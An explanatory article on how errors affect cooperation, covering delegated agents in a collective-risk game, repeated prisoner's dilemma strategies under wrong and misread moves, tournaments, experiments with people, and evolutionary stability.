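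Reprogramming did keep people trying after a failure. In the second game, members of delegating groups that had failed the first raised their contributions far more than members of groups that had succeeded, who tended to cut theirs. A delegating group's first result did not significantly affect its chances of success in the second game. When people played for themselves, groups that had failed contributed much less the second time and were less likely to succeed than groups that had reached the target.

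The researchers suggest that people who delegate may see a low payment as a mistake rather than a betrayal, or may be calmer because they decide in advance. The delegating groups may instead have been more patient because they could see one another's settings, which Terrucha and colleagues also raise as a hypothesis for future work. Between the games, people who had delegated could see how everyone else had programmed their agents, so they could tell that a partner who paid little had not necessarily planned to. People who played for themselves had no such information. A designer could let people see these settings with or without a long commitment.

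The contrast is also tentative, because only 7 of the 44 groups that played for themselves failed the first game, compared with 29 of the 71 delegating groups. In addition, members of failed delegating groups had mostly contributed too little at first, so their contributions would have tended to rise even if they had filled in the table again without considering the result.

People can also be quick to blame agents. In the mixed groups of 2022, 12 of the 15 people whose groups failed believed that the humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed slightly more.

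### Why the two experiments disagree

Terrucha and colleagues point to three differences from the 2022 experiment: the set of possible payments, the size of the group and the risk. The 2025 experiment varied only the set of payments, so the evidence is strongest for that difference. A person who can pay 1 unit can be a little selfish without paying nothing, which the researchers think provokes the other members less. She can also cover a one-unit shortfall. This helps explain why people playing for themselves did so well with five possible payments, though the improvement over groups with three was not statistically significant.

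It cannot explain why delegates led in 2022, when everyone had three possible payments, but only tied in 2025 under the same restriction. Group size may matter. A person in a group of six has to keep track of five partners and may get annoyed with them, while an agent responds only to their combined payment. In the 2024 model, delegation also leads over a wider range of errors when groups are larger.

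A safety margin is worth more when the risk is higher. If the totals of groups of four follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, groups that average 80 succeed half the time, and groups that average 92 succeed about 79 per cent of the time. At a 50 per cent risk, members can expect between 14 and 15 units each in either case, so the extra payments gain them almost nothing. At a 90 per cent risk, the higher average raises their expected earnings from about 10 units to about 13. Principals in 2022 thus had a good reason to choose generous agents. Generosity also cost them less, because their agents stopped paying automatically once the fund was full.

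Part of the disagreement may be chance. The 2022 lead comes from 12 groups of people and 23 of delegates, and it would not be very surprising even if delegation had no effect on success when only three payments are possible. The failure of delegates with five possible payments is harder to attribute to chance, because it appeared in both games and the sample was larger.

### Nobody counted the errors

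Neither experiment measured an error rate, so their results cannot be placed on the 2024 model's scale of error probabilities. Terrucha and colleagues attribute near misses to "precision errors" in the agents' algorithms, but a near miss does not show that anyone entered a wrong setting. The principal who chose a switch point of 40 may have miscalculated or expected more generous partners. If one of the other three delegates had paid 4 in every round, the same settings would have brought the fund to 96. Some principals may have gambled on purpose, since a group that pays nothing is no worse off on average when the risk is 50 per cent.

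To separate these cases, researchers would need to know what each principal wanted. Before the game, they could ask principals what the agent should pay in a few sample situations, then compare the answers with the entries in the table to get an error rate for each setting. They would need a similar record of intended payments for people playing in person, because a slip that someone offsets two rounds later does not show in the final total.

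## Wrong moves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Errors are easier to study in models of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because theorists choose the error rate and can follow a single wrong move through the rest of the game. Suppose all errors are implementation errors, so both players see the actual moves. The payoffs are again 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects.

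### How one defection echoes

Ann and Bob both play tit-for-tat. In round three Ann defects by accident, and nobody makes another mistake.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | C | C | **D** | C | D | C |
| Bob | C | C | C | D | C | D |

In round four, Bob copies Ann's defection while Ann copies Bob's cooperation. They swap roles in round five and keep swapping until the game ends. Each alternates between 5 and 0 points, averaging 2.5 per round instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. Ann punishes Bob for retaliating against her own slip because tit-for-tat depends only on the other player's last move.

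A second slip can end the feud or make it worse. In every round of the feud, one player is about to cooperate and the other to defect. If the player about to defect cooperates by accident, both have cooperated and they keep cooperating. An equally likely slip by the other player makes both defect, and they keep defecting until one more slip by either restarts the feud.

Now let every move flip with probability *e*, and write *c*ₜ for the probability that a player cooperates in round *t*. A tit-for-tat player cooperates if the partner cooperated in the previous round and the move does not flip, or if the partner defected and the move does flip:

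*c*ₜ = (1 − *e*)*c*ₜ₋₁ + *e*(1 − *c*ₜ₋₁)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives *c*ₜ − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*c*ₜ₋₁ − ½). The distance from one half therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e* in every round. Both players mean to cooperate in round one, as if each were copying a cooperative move in round zero, so the distance starts at ½ and

*c*ₜ = ½(1 + (1 − 2*e*)ᵗ)

With *e* = 0.01, this is ½(1 + 0.817) ≈ 0.91 in round 10 and ½(1 + 0.133) ≈ 0.57 in round 100.

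Ann's move in round *t* depends on Bob's move in round *t* − 1, which depends on Ann's in round *t* − 2, and so on. Bob's move in round *t* traces back through the other half of the moves. The two chains share no slips, so the players' moves in any one round are independent of each other. In the long run each player cooperates half the time, so all four outcomes are equally common and the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both players tossed a coin before every move. The formula of Boerlijst and colleagues also gives 2.25.

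Any positive error rate eventually brings the average payoff to 2.25 per round, and a lower rate only delays this. At 1 per cent per move, the gap between the probability of cooperation and one half halves about every 34 rounds, and at 0.1 per cent about every 346. The damage therefore depends heavily on how long the game lasts. With a 1 per cent error rate, two tit-for-tat players average about 2.94 per round over ten rounds and 2.62 over a hundred.

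### Generosity

Generous tit-for-tat ends the feud by sometimes leaving a defection unpunished. If Ann defects by mistake, Bob still cooperates in the next round with probability *g*, and mutual cooperation resumes. If he retaliates instead, Ann cooperates in the following round with the same probability.

The best *g* is as high as possible without making it profitable to defect on purpose. Write *T* for the payoff to a lone defector (5), *R* for mutual cooperation (3), *P* for mutual defection (1) and *S* for a lone cooperator (0). A partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains *T* − *R* at first. In the next round she meets retaliation with probability 1 − *g* and loses *R* − *S*. Defecting once does not pay as long as (1 − *g*)(*R* − *S*) is at least *T* − *R*. A partner who always defects gets *T* with probability *g* and *P* otherwise, which must not exceed *R*.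 Together these conditions give

*g* = the smaller of 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)

With these payoffs, the two values are 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and 2/4 = 1/2, so *g* is the smaller one, 1/3. At this value, a player who defects once gains 2 points and then loses 2 on average.

To find what two generous players earn when 1 per cent of moves flip, let *s* be the long-run share of rounds in which each cooperates. After a cooperative move the partner cooperates with probability 0.99. After a defection the probability is ⅓ × 0.99 + ⅔ × 0.01, or about 0.337. In the long run *s* stays constant, so

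*s* = 0.99*s* + 0.337(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 0.337/0.347 ≈ 0.971

The players' moves are again independent within a round, so the average payoff is 3*s*² + 5*s*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *s*)², or about 2.97.

An agent that forgives deliberate defections loses payoff, and *g* only limits the loss. *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* proves more generally that noise creates a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit.

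### Contrition

Contrite tit-for-tat tracks who is in the wrong by assigning each player good or bad standing. A player is in good standing after cooperating or after a justified defection, meaning one made while in good standing against a partner in bad standing. Any other defection puts the player in bad standing. The strategy defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing.

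After Ann's slip in round three, the game between two contrite players runs like this:

| Round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's move | C | **D** | C | C |
| Ann's standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Bob's move | C | C | D | C |
| Bob's standing | good | good | good | good |

Bob defects in round four, as he would under tit-for-tat, but his defection is justified and doesn't lower his standing. Ann therefore has no reason to defect in return, and the defections end after a single retaliation. Ann gets 5 and then 0, and Bob gets 0 and then 5, so each earns one point less than the 6 they would have earned by cooperating in both rounds.

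Neither player needs to know whether Ann meant to defect, because standing depends only on the moves. But both must have seen the same moves, so a misread move can lead contrite players to defect against each other.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift takes a less intuitive route, through a round in which both players defect.

| Round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's move | C | **D** | D | C |
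| Ann's payoff | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Bob's move | C | C | D | C |
| Bob's payoff | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Ann's accidental defection earns her 5, so she repeats it. Bob gets 0, so he switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation.

Two win-stay, lose-shift players always intend the same move. Both intend to cooperate if their last moves matched and to defect if not. At a 1 per cent error rate, their actual moves differ whenever exactly one of them slips, which has probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198. Both then intend to defect in the next round, so mutual defection has a probability of about 0.0195, and mutual cooperation has the remaining 0.9607. The long-run average payoff is 3 × 0.9607 + 1 × 0.0195 + 2.5 × 0.0198, or about 2.95.

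Only Bob loses from Ann's mistake. Over rounds three and four, she gets 5 + 1 = 6, as much as if both had cooperated, while he gets 1. She could therefore defect on purpose and lose nothing, and if the game might end after round three, she would gain on average. Boerlijst and colleagues show that win-stay, lose-shift can resist invasion by other strategies only if *T* + *wP* is less than *R* + *wR*, where *w* is the probability of another round. With these payoffs, that means 5 + *w* < 3 + 3*w*, which no probability satisfies. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 5, any *w* above one half would satisfy the condition.

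Win-stay, lose-shift also needs players to move at the same time to recover from an accidental defection. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) shows that when players take turns, one accidental defection sends two win-stay, lose-shift players into a six-turn cycle, and they never return to steady cooperation. Firm But Fair, a strategy that cooperates except after being exploited, recovers when players take turns but gets stuck in a cycle of retaliation when they move at the same time.

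### The cost of a slip

A pair that cooperates earns 6 points per round between them. A round in which only one defects brings 5, and a round of mutual defection brings 2. The cost of an isolated slip to the pair is then a matter of counting rounds:

| Both players use | Rounds before cooperation resumes | Cost to the pair | Long-run payoff each, 1% of moves flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | No end without another slip | 1 point per round | 2.25 |
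| Generous tit-for-tat | 3 on average | 3 points | 2.97 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 points | 2.98 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 5 points | 2.95 |

With two players and a 1 per cent error rate, one slip occurs about every 50 rounds. Two contrite players together lose 2 points per slip, or about 2/50 = 0.04 points per round. Each player therefore loses about 0.02 points per round, which gives the 2.98 in the table.

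All three repairs recover most of what tit-for-tat loses. At this error rate, using any of them adds about 0.7 points per round, while using the best instead of the worst adds 0.03. These figures hold only if both players use the same repair.

### Repairs that do not fit together

Suppose Ann is contrite and Bob plays win-stay, lose-shift, and Bob slips in round three.

| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
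|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (contrite) | C | D | D | C | D |
| Bob (win-stay, lose-shift) | **D** | D | C | D | D |

In round four, Ann defects to punish Bob, and Bob defects again because he has just earned 5. That puts him in the wrong again, so Ann also defects in round five. Bob cooperates in round five because both players defected in round four, but he earns 0 and switches back to defecting in round six. Round seven is the same as round four, and the cycle repeats until one of them slips. Each player averages 2 points per round during the cycle. If slips are rare, the formula that Boerlijst and colleagues derive for this match gives each player about 2.33 points per round in the long run, only slightly more than two tit-for-tat players earn. Two principals could each give their delegate a sound rule for recovering from errors and still lose most of the benefit because neither knew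 which rule the other had chosen.

Contrition also falls short against ordinary tit-for-tat. Suppose Ann is contrite and Bob plays tit-for-tat. If Ann slips, she accepts Bob's retaliation and cooperation resumes. If Bob slips, Ann retaliates, and Bob copies her defection because tit-for-tat doesn't take standing into account. Ann then considers herself wronged again, and the feud continues. A contrite player repairs her own mistakes but relies on her partner to repair his. Accounting for the slips that start and end such feuds, she earns about 2.56 per round when errors are rare. A generous player in the same position earns close to 3, because she can also forgive Bob's mistakes.

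*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared strategies using tournaments, simulations of changing populations and theoretical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrite tit-for-tat did even better because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

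### Tournaments with noise

In a computer tournament, each program plays every other and the highest average score wins. Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two such tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised, both without noise. In *When in Doubt*, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a tournament with noise to look for better strategies. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly, and the effective strategies were generous, meaning that they cooperated more than their partners did.

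In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues reran the tournament with the original code for its 63 entries. Without noise, tit-for-tat won again, and players cooperated in 75 per cent of moves. When the researchers flipped 1 per cent of moves, cooperation fell to 65 per cent and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten.

One entry that overtook tit-for-tat, by Otto Borufsen, had come third in the original tournament. It plays much like tit-for-tat but has extra rules for escaping alternating defections and mutual defection, the two states in which errors leave tit-for-tat players stuck. Every 25 moves it also checks whether its opponent looks random or mostly hostile, and if so it starts defecting. These rules helped it little in games without errors.

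However, the rerun does not support generosity as a general rule. The winner cooperated in only 61 per cent of its moves, compared with 70 per cent for tit-for-tat, and programs that cooperated less than their partners tended to do better. Bendor and colleagues found the reverse. The two results come from different sets of players, and a program's score depends on which others it plays. The 63 entries did not include generous tit-for-tat, so the rerun did not test it.

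Knight and colleagues also point out that judging these programs under noise is somewhat unfair, because their designers might have added ways to handle errors if the rules had mentioned any. That makes the field a good example of players who have not adapted to errors. The researchers also ran a larger tournament of 272 strategies, many of them designed or trained much later, in which the best original entry came fifth with 1 per cent noise and third with 5 per cent.

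### What people do when moves go wrong

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied how people handle slips by having 384 participants at Harvard play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted eight rounds on average, and participants then moved on to a new partner. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment.

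In most sessions, the computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. For the highest benefit, the researchers also ran sessions with probabilities of 1/16 and 0. Participants knew the error rate and were told when their own move had been reversed. They saw their partner's move only after any reversal, so they could not tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one.

With an error rate of 1/8, the formula for tit-for-tat predicts that two such players would be cooperating only about 55 per cent of the time by round eight. These were the results for the highest benefit, over the last four games of each session:

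| Error rate per move | Cooperation, all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Leniency is the share of people who kept cooperating right after a partner's first defection, when both had cooperated until then. Forgiveness is how often people who had started out cooperating went back to it in the round after they punished a defection.

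At an error rate of 1/16, cooperation rose slightly, but not statistically significantly, and people became much more lenient and forgiving. At 1/8, cooperation fell sharply. People were still more forgiving than without errors but, to the researchers' surprise, less lenient than at 1/16.

Cooperation also depended on the size of its benefit. When the benefit was only 3 points for a cost of 2, always defecting was the only equilibrium (the only strategy that is a best reply to itself). People cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds, and those who always defected earned the most. With benefits of 4, 5 and 8 points, cooperation was 49, 61 and 59 per cent at the same error rate.

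### The strategies people chose

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which of 20 strategies best explained the participants' choices. They found nobody using win-stay, lose-shift, even where it was an equilibrium. It would have earned much less than the common cooperative strategies against the actual mix of players, so people seem to have been right to avoid it. Most of the leniency also did not come from forgiving at random, which is how generous tit-for-tat forgives. Contrite tit-for-tat was not among the 20 candidates, so the estimates cannot show whether anyone used it.

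Instead, many people waited for further defections before retaliating. A common choice was tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, so a single slip leads to just one uneven round. With the 5-3-1-0 payoffs and a 1 per cent error rate, two such players would earn about 2.99 each, more than with any of the three standard repairs. At the 1/16 error rate, an estimated 42 per cent of players used an even more lenient version, which defects only after three defections in a row.

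A partner can exploit tit-for-two-tats by defecting every other round, which is never punished and earns an average of 4 instead of 3. Hardly anyone in the experiment tried this. Some exploitative strategies would have earned slightly more than the best cooperative ones, but at the highest benefit the difference was only 0.2 per cent. A delegate that always waits for two defections might be exploited more often if other principals could study its settings.

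Plain tit-for-tat did better than the theory of long games suggests. At the highest benefit and an error rate of 1/8, the researchers calculated that it would earn about 29.0 points per game against the actual mix of players, compared with 29.7 for tit-for-two-tats. An echo of retaliation cannot lower scores much in eight rounds, particularly if the partner is likely to forgive a defection.

Always defecting would have earned only 21.0, yet an estimated 23 per cent of players did it. The researchers suggest that errors make it hard for these players to learn a better strategy. Someone who expects others to defect and never tries cooperating sees many defections and can't tell that some are accidental.

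In a questionnaire, many participants explained that they had been lenient because they thought the first defection was an error. Their leniency does not seem to have come from kindness, since the amount they gave in a later dictator game did not predict how lenient they had been.

### When rare errors help cooperation

Errors can also make uncooperative habits easier to displace. Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, explains this with a population in which everybody cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. If anyone breaks the pattern, both players defect forever. In his example, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and when only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Everybody therefore averages 1 per round, half of what they would get by always cooperating.

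Without errors, no newcomer can change this, because one who breaks the pattern faces defection for the rest of the game and one who keeps to it earns no more than anyone else. With occasional errors, the pattern sometimes breaks by accident. A newcomer can follow the pattern until that happens, then cooperate once as a signal. If the partner also cooperates, the two go on cooperating. Otherwise, the newcomer defects from then on. The newcomer loses one point by signaling to a partner who plays the old strategy, but two newcomers who meet each earn 2 points per round after the break instead of nothing. In a long game, the newcomers therefore do better and spread.

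Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin generalized this to evolutionarily stable strategies, which no small group of newcomers can displace once everybody uses them. If errors are rare enough and players care enough about the future, any such strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma must earn nearly the full payoff from cooperation. They also proved that stable cooperative strategies exist. Win-stay, lose-shift is one of them under the payoffs in Maskin's example, where defecting once and then suffering mutual defection earns 3 points over two rounds, compared with 4 for cooperating in both.

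An earlier paper, Boyd's *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), reached a more mixed conclusion. Without errors, no strategy that avoids random choices can be evolutionarily stable, because some situations never arise and a rival strategy can differ in those situations without lowering its payoff. Errors make every situation possible, so a strategy that responds best in all of them can be evolutionarily stable. Both a modified tit-for-tat and always defecting meet this condition.

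The two conclusions differ partly because they make different assumptions about how often newcomers meet and how much future payoffs count. A newcomer in a population of defectors loses some payoff each time it signals to a stranger, and gains only when the stranger is another newcomer. If such meetings are rare and future payoffs count for noticeably less than present ones, signalling loses more than it gains. Fudenberg and Maskin's result requires the payoff lost to a short signal to be negligible compared with the gains from the cooperation that might follow.

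Simulations by Boerlijst and colleagues give some idea of what happens between these extremes. They started with populations that always defected, flipped 0.1 per cent of moves and let random new strategies appear. When a lone defector's payoff was 5.5, all 100 runs ended in cooperation, 79 of them with contrite tit-for-tat or close variants. When the payoff was 3.5, 91 runs ended in cooperation, and the other nine got stuck in a strategy that alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Contrite strategies had an advantage because the simulation gave every strategy access to the players' standing. Since every run included errors, the simulations cannot show how much of the cooperation was due to errors.

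Errors also help only in certain games and with certain payoffs. In *Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, errors stabilise conditional cooperation only if its benefits are neither too low nor too high. Maskin shows that in games where the players disagree about which efficient outcome is best, a wasteful strategy can remain stable even with errors. This can happen when the first player to depart from the strategy must accept the worse side of an unequal but efficient outcome for ever. After an accidental departure, the players already get the largest possible total, so a newcomer cannot use signals to reach a higher one.

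## Misread moves and why they can be harder to repair

After a misread move, unlike after a wrong move, the two players have different records of the game, and neither has any reason to doubt their own.

Suppose Ann and Bob have cooperated from the start, and in round three Bob mistakes Ann's cooperation for a defection. He can only make this mistake if he doesn't know his score yet, because he could work out from a payoff of 3 instead of 0 that Ann had cooperated. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) derives its main results for players who know their payoffs exactly, so their only errors are wrong moves. Misreadings matter when payoffs arrive late or are uncertain, as they might for a delegate that reads a log of moves and learns its score at the end.

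### One misreading under three strategies

If both play tit-for-tat, Bob retaliates in round four for a defection that never happened, Ann retaliates for his retaliation, and the feud continues as it would after a wrong move:

| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | C (Bob reads D) | C | D | C |
| Bob | C | D | C | D |

If both play contrite tit-for-tat, they make exactly the same moves. Contrition would normally end the feud, because the player in the wrong accepts punishment. But here neither player is in the wrong according to their own record:

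| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's standing, in Bob's record | bad | good | bad | good |
| Bob's standing, in Ann's record | good | bad | good | bad |

In round four, Bob thinks he is punishing Ann for her defection, while Ann sees him defect for no reason. She punishes him in round five. Bob believes his own defection was justified, so he sees hers as a new offence. Boerlijst and colleagues work through the same case and find that each player averages 2.5 points per round after the misreading, the same as under plain tit-for-tat.

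Win-stay, lose-shift recovers:

| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's move | C (Bob reads D) | C | D | C |
| Ann's payoff | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Bob's move | C | D | D | C |
| Bob's payoff | 3 (he thinks 0) | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Bob thinks he got 0 in round three, so he switches to defection. After the usual round of mutual defection, the pair returns to cooperation. Together they lose 5 points, the same as after a wrong move. The whole loss falls on Ann, although she played and read every move correctly.

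### When a misreading is just a late slip

Under tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, misreading one move always reverses the player's own next move. Bob's misreading in round three therefore has the same effect as a slip of his own in round four. Both players see his round-four defection correctly, and both strategies look back only one round, so their disagreement about round three no longer matters.

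If Bob is a contrite player and defects by accident in round four, he knows he is in the wrong and accepts one retaliation. But if he defects because he misread the other player's move, he thinks he was entitled to defect.

Long-run payoffs show how much this matters. The left column repeats the earlier results for wrong moves, and the right one assumes that each player misreads 1 per cent of the partner's moves and makes no other errors:

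| Both players use | 1% of moves flipped | 1% of moves misread |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.97 | 2.98 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 2.25 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.95 |

Contrite tit-for-tat falls from first place to a tie for last when the errors are misreadings instead of wrong moves. If misreadings are the only errors, a contrite player never finds herself at fault, so she treats every defection by her partner as unjustified and defects in return, just as a plain tit-for-tat player would. Generous tit-for-tat does slightly better with misreadings than with wrong moves, because a third of the time the player forgives the imagined defection and the error has no effect on play.

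Boerlijst and colleagues also tested two less familiar strategies, Remorse and Prudent Pavlov. Remorse cooperates only if it is in bad standing or if both players cooperated in the previous round. It copes with wrong moves, but after a misreading it does even worse than tit-for-tat, averaging 1.75 points per round. Prudent Pavlov, a variant of win-stay, lose-shift, recovers from both types of error. It cooperates again after two rounds of mutual defection instead of one. It tracks only its own defections, so it can't record its partner's standing incorrectly.

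The extra round of defection increases the points lost to a misreading from 5 to 9, but it also makes the strategy harder to exploit. Prudent Pavlov can resist invasion if 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² is greater than 5 + *w* + *w*², where *w* is the probability of another round. This holds when *w* is above about 0.62, while ordinary win-stay, lose-shift cannot resist invasion at any *w* with these payoffs. Prudent Pavlov is weak against a partner who always defects, because it cooperates with that partner every third round.

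### Strategies that ignore what they see

A misreading cannot affect a strategy that ignores the partner's moves. Ioannou (2014), in *Asymptotic behavior of strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, distinguishes three errors: making a wrong move, misreading the partner's move and misreading one's own. An example of misreading a partner is the Soviet downing of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, after the airliner had strayed into prohibited airspace. Soviet officials later said it had been on a spy mission.

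Always-cooperate and always-defect are affected only by wrong moves, not by misreading either player's move. Win-stay, lose-shift is vulnerable to all three errors because it compares the two players' moves. Tit-for-tat, which Ioannou's 2014 paper does not analyse, is vulnerable to wrong moves and to misreading the other player's move, but not to misreading its own last move, which it never consults.

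Immunity to misread moves can favour defection. Ioannou finds that always-defect is the best reply to all three strategies studied (always-defect, always-cooperate, and win-stay, lose-shift) when error levels are low, all three types of error are equally likely, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against a constant defector, a win-stay, lose-shift player alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points per round. Two win-stay, lose-shift players also get 3 each without errors, but errors reduce their payoffs more than the defector's.

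### Simulations of evolving automata

*Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors* (Ioannou, 2013) compared the two main error types in evolving populations of finite automata, simple machines that are always in one of a few internal states. Each state specifies a move and, for each move the partner appears to make, the next state. Tit-for-tat needs two states, and these machines could have up to eight.

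Each simulation began with 30 random machines. Every machine played 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of the others and against a copy of itself. The 20 with the highest scores went on to the next generation, along with 10 mutated copies of machines that had done well. This continued for 500 generations, and Ioannou ran 30 simulations at each error level.

With no errors, or with 1 per cent of both types, a variety of machines won, all of which responded to their partners. As errors became more common, the machines used fewer states, returned cooperation less often and forgave less, until always-defect took over. The table gives the number of simulations it won out of 30:

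| Error rate per move | Both types | Misreadings only | Wrong moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| 3% | 22 | 11 | 5 |
| 4% | 25 | 19 | 9 |
| 10% | 27 | 26 | 25 |

Always-defect won half the simulations at an error rate of 2 per cent with both types of error, between 3.8 and 3.9 per cent with misreadings alone, and 5.3 per cent with wrong moves alone. Among error rates of up to 10 per cent, the two types differed most at 5 per cent, where always-defect won 24 simulations with misreadings alone and 12 with wrong moves alone. It won with either type alone at 10 per cent, but with neither at 1 per cent.

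Ioannou suggests that the threshold is lower with both types of error because two sources of uncertainty add randomness. Adding the two error rates explains most of the difference. A machine that misreads 2 per cent of moves and also gets 2 per cent of its own moves wrong has a total error rate of nearly 4 per cent, which is about the threshold for misreadings alone.

The thresholds also depend on how evolution works in the model. Ioannou found that higher mutation rates strongly favoured always-defect, because a partner with random faults is rarely worth cooperating with.

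### Why misreadings did more damage in the simulations

Ioannou's explanation is that misreadings don't change what always-defect does, but wrong moves do. If a cooperative machine mistakes a defection for cooperation, it cooperates in return and the defector gets 5 points. When always-defect cooperates by accident, it loses 1 or 2 points and its partner gains 3 or 4. Wrong moves therefore reduce the advantage of defecting.

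This effect is narrower than the failure of contrition. The machines in these simulations do not respond to their own slips, because each machine's next state depends only on its current state and its partner's apparent move. If Ann's machine defects by accident, it carries on as if it had cooperated, while Bob's reacts to a defection. Both machines would go through the same states if Ann's had cooperated and Bob's had misread the move, and only the points for that round would differ.

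The simulations therefore could not show how much it helps an agent to know that it made a move by mistake. Agents that can see their own actual moves can make repairs that these machines could not, and the gap between the two error types could be wider for them.

Misreadings also lowered average payoffs more than wrong moves did. Payoffs were lower with misreadings alone than with both types of error at the same rate, so adding wrong moves helped. Ioannou attributes this partly to cooperative machines surviving better when moves go wrong. But always-defect won more simulations with both types of error than with misreadings alone, so having fewer defectors is unlikely to be the reason. A simpler explanation is that wrong moves make defectors cooperate by accident. Two players who always defect get exactly 1 point per round if they only misread each other, and about 1.12 if 4 per cent of their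 moves go wrong.

Ioannou concludes that people should reduce perception errors first, through better training and transparent communication. The results support this priority when error rates are a few per cent, but give little reason for it at 10 per cent.

### Why punishment is hard to coordinate

Economists study misreadings as private monitoring, in which each player gets their own signal of what the others did. For example, firms in a cartel cannot see one another's secret discounts and must infer them from their own sales. Kandori (2001) explains in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that the mathematics is difficult because the players have no common information.

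Wolitzky's lecture slides *Topics in Repeated Games* (2024) show the problem in a two-period game. In period one, Ann and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 3. In period two, each chooses "good" or "bad". They get 3 each if both choose good, 1 each if both choose bad and nothing if their choices differ.

If both agents can see what happened in period one, they can agree to choose good in period two after mutual cooperation and bad otherwise. Cooperating then earns 2 + 3 = 5 and defecting earns 3 + 1 = 4, so both cooperate.

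Now suppose each player gets only a private signal of how period one went, and one player's signal gives no clue to the other's. Ann receives a bad signal. She knows Bob's plan was to cooperate, so she attributes the signal to noise. She also has no reason to think Bob's signal was bad, so he will probably choose good. Choosing bad is better for her only if the chance that he chooses good is below one in four. She therefore ignores the signal and chooses good.

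Bob can also work out that Ann will ignore bad signals, so he can defect in period one and earn 3 + 3 = 6. The same is true for Ann, so neither cooperates. Wolitzky proves that this happens however rare the false signals are, as long as each player follows a definite plan that is strictly better than any alternative.

Even if Ann's signal about Bob is right 99 per cent of the time, she cannot punish him because she doesn't know whether he thinks a punishment is due. If their signals nearly always agreed, a bad signal would mean that Bob had probably seen a bad one too, and the original agreement would work again.

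### Short memories and indifferent partners

Cooperation can fail even when players' signals nearly always agree, if their strategies have long memories. Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, examine which equilibria of games where everyone sees the same signals survive small disagreements. An equilibrium survives if behaviour depends only on a fixed number of recent signals and disagreements are rare enough. It typically doesn't survive if an early signal can affect behaviour indefinitely, because players can end up following different branches of the plan without knowing it.

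Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift use only the previous round, so they do not retain older disagreements. Contrite tit-for-tat has no such limit. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that in a run of alternating defections only the player who started it is in the wrong, and the run may have started earlier than any fixed memory reaches. The guarantee for short memories therefore does not cover contrite tit-for-tat.

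Another solution is to make the partner's beliefs irrelevant. Boerlijst and colleagues construct strategies that give every opponent the same long-run payoff. With the usual payoffs, one of these always cooperates if the partner cooperated in the previous round. If the partner defected, the strategy cooperates with probability 1/3 if it had cooperated and 2/3 if it had defected. Any partner then averages 3 points per round. For instance, a partner who always defects meets cooperation half the time and averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3.

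A partner who is indifferent between cooperating and defecting loses nothing by cooperating, whatever they believe about who misread what. Wolitzky describes equilibria that rely on this indifference but doubts that they are realistic, because even a slight preference for one move should then decide what people do. Randomising in the first period can also help, because a bad signal is informative if the partner sometimes does defect. Public communication can help too, and Mailath and Morris say their results underline its importance.

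### Misreadings that everyone shares

The difference between the two error types can disappear when cooperation depends on reputation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* models a large population whose members meet in random pairs. One member of each pair can give the other a benefit *b* at a personal cost *c*, and everyone then updates the potential giver's reputation. Under a rule called Stern Judging, people earn a good reputation by helping someone good or refusing to help someone bad, and a bad reputation otherwise.

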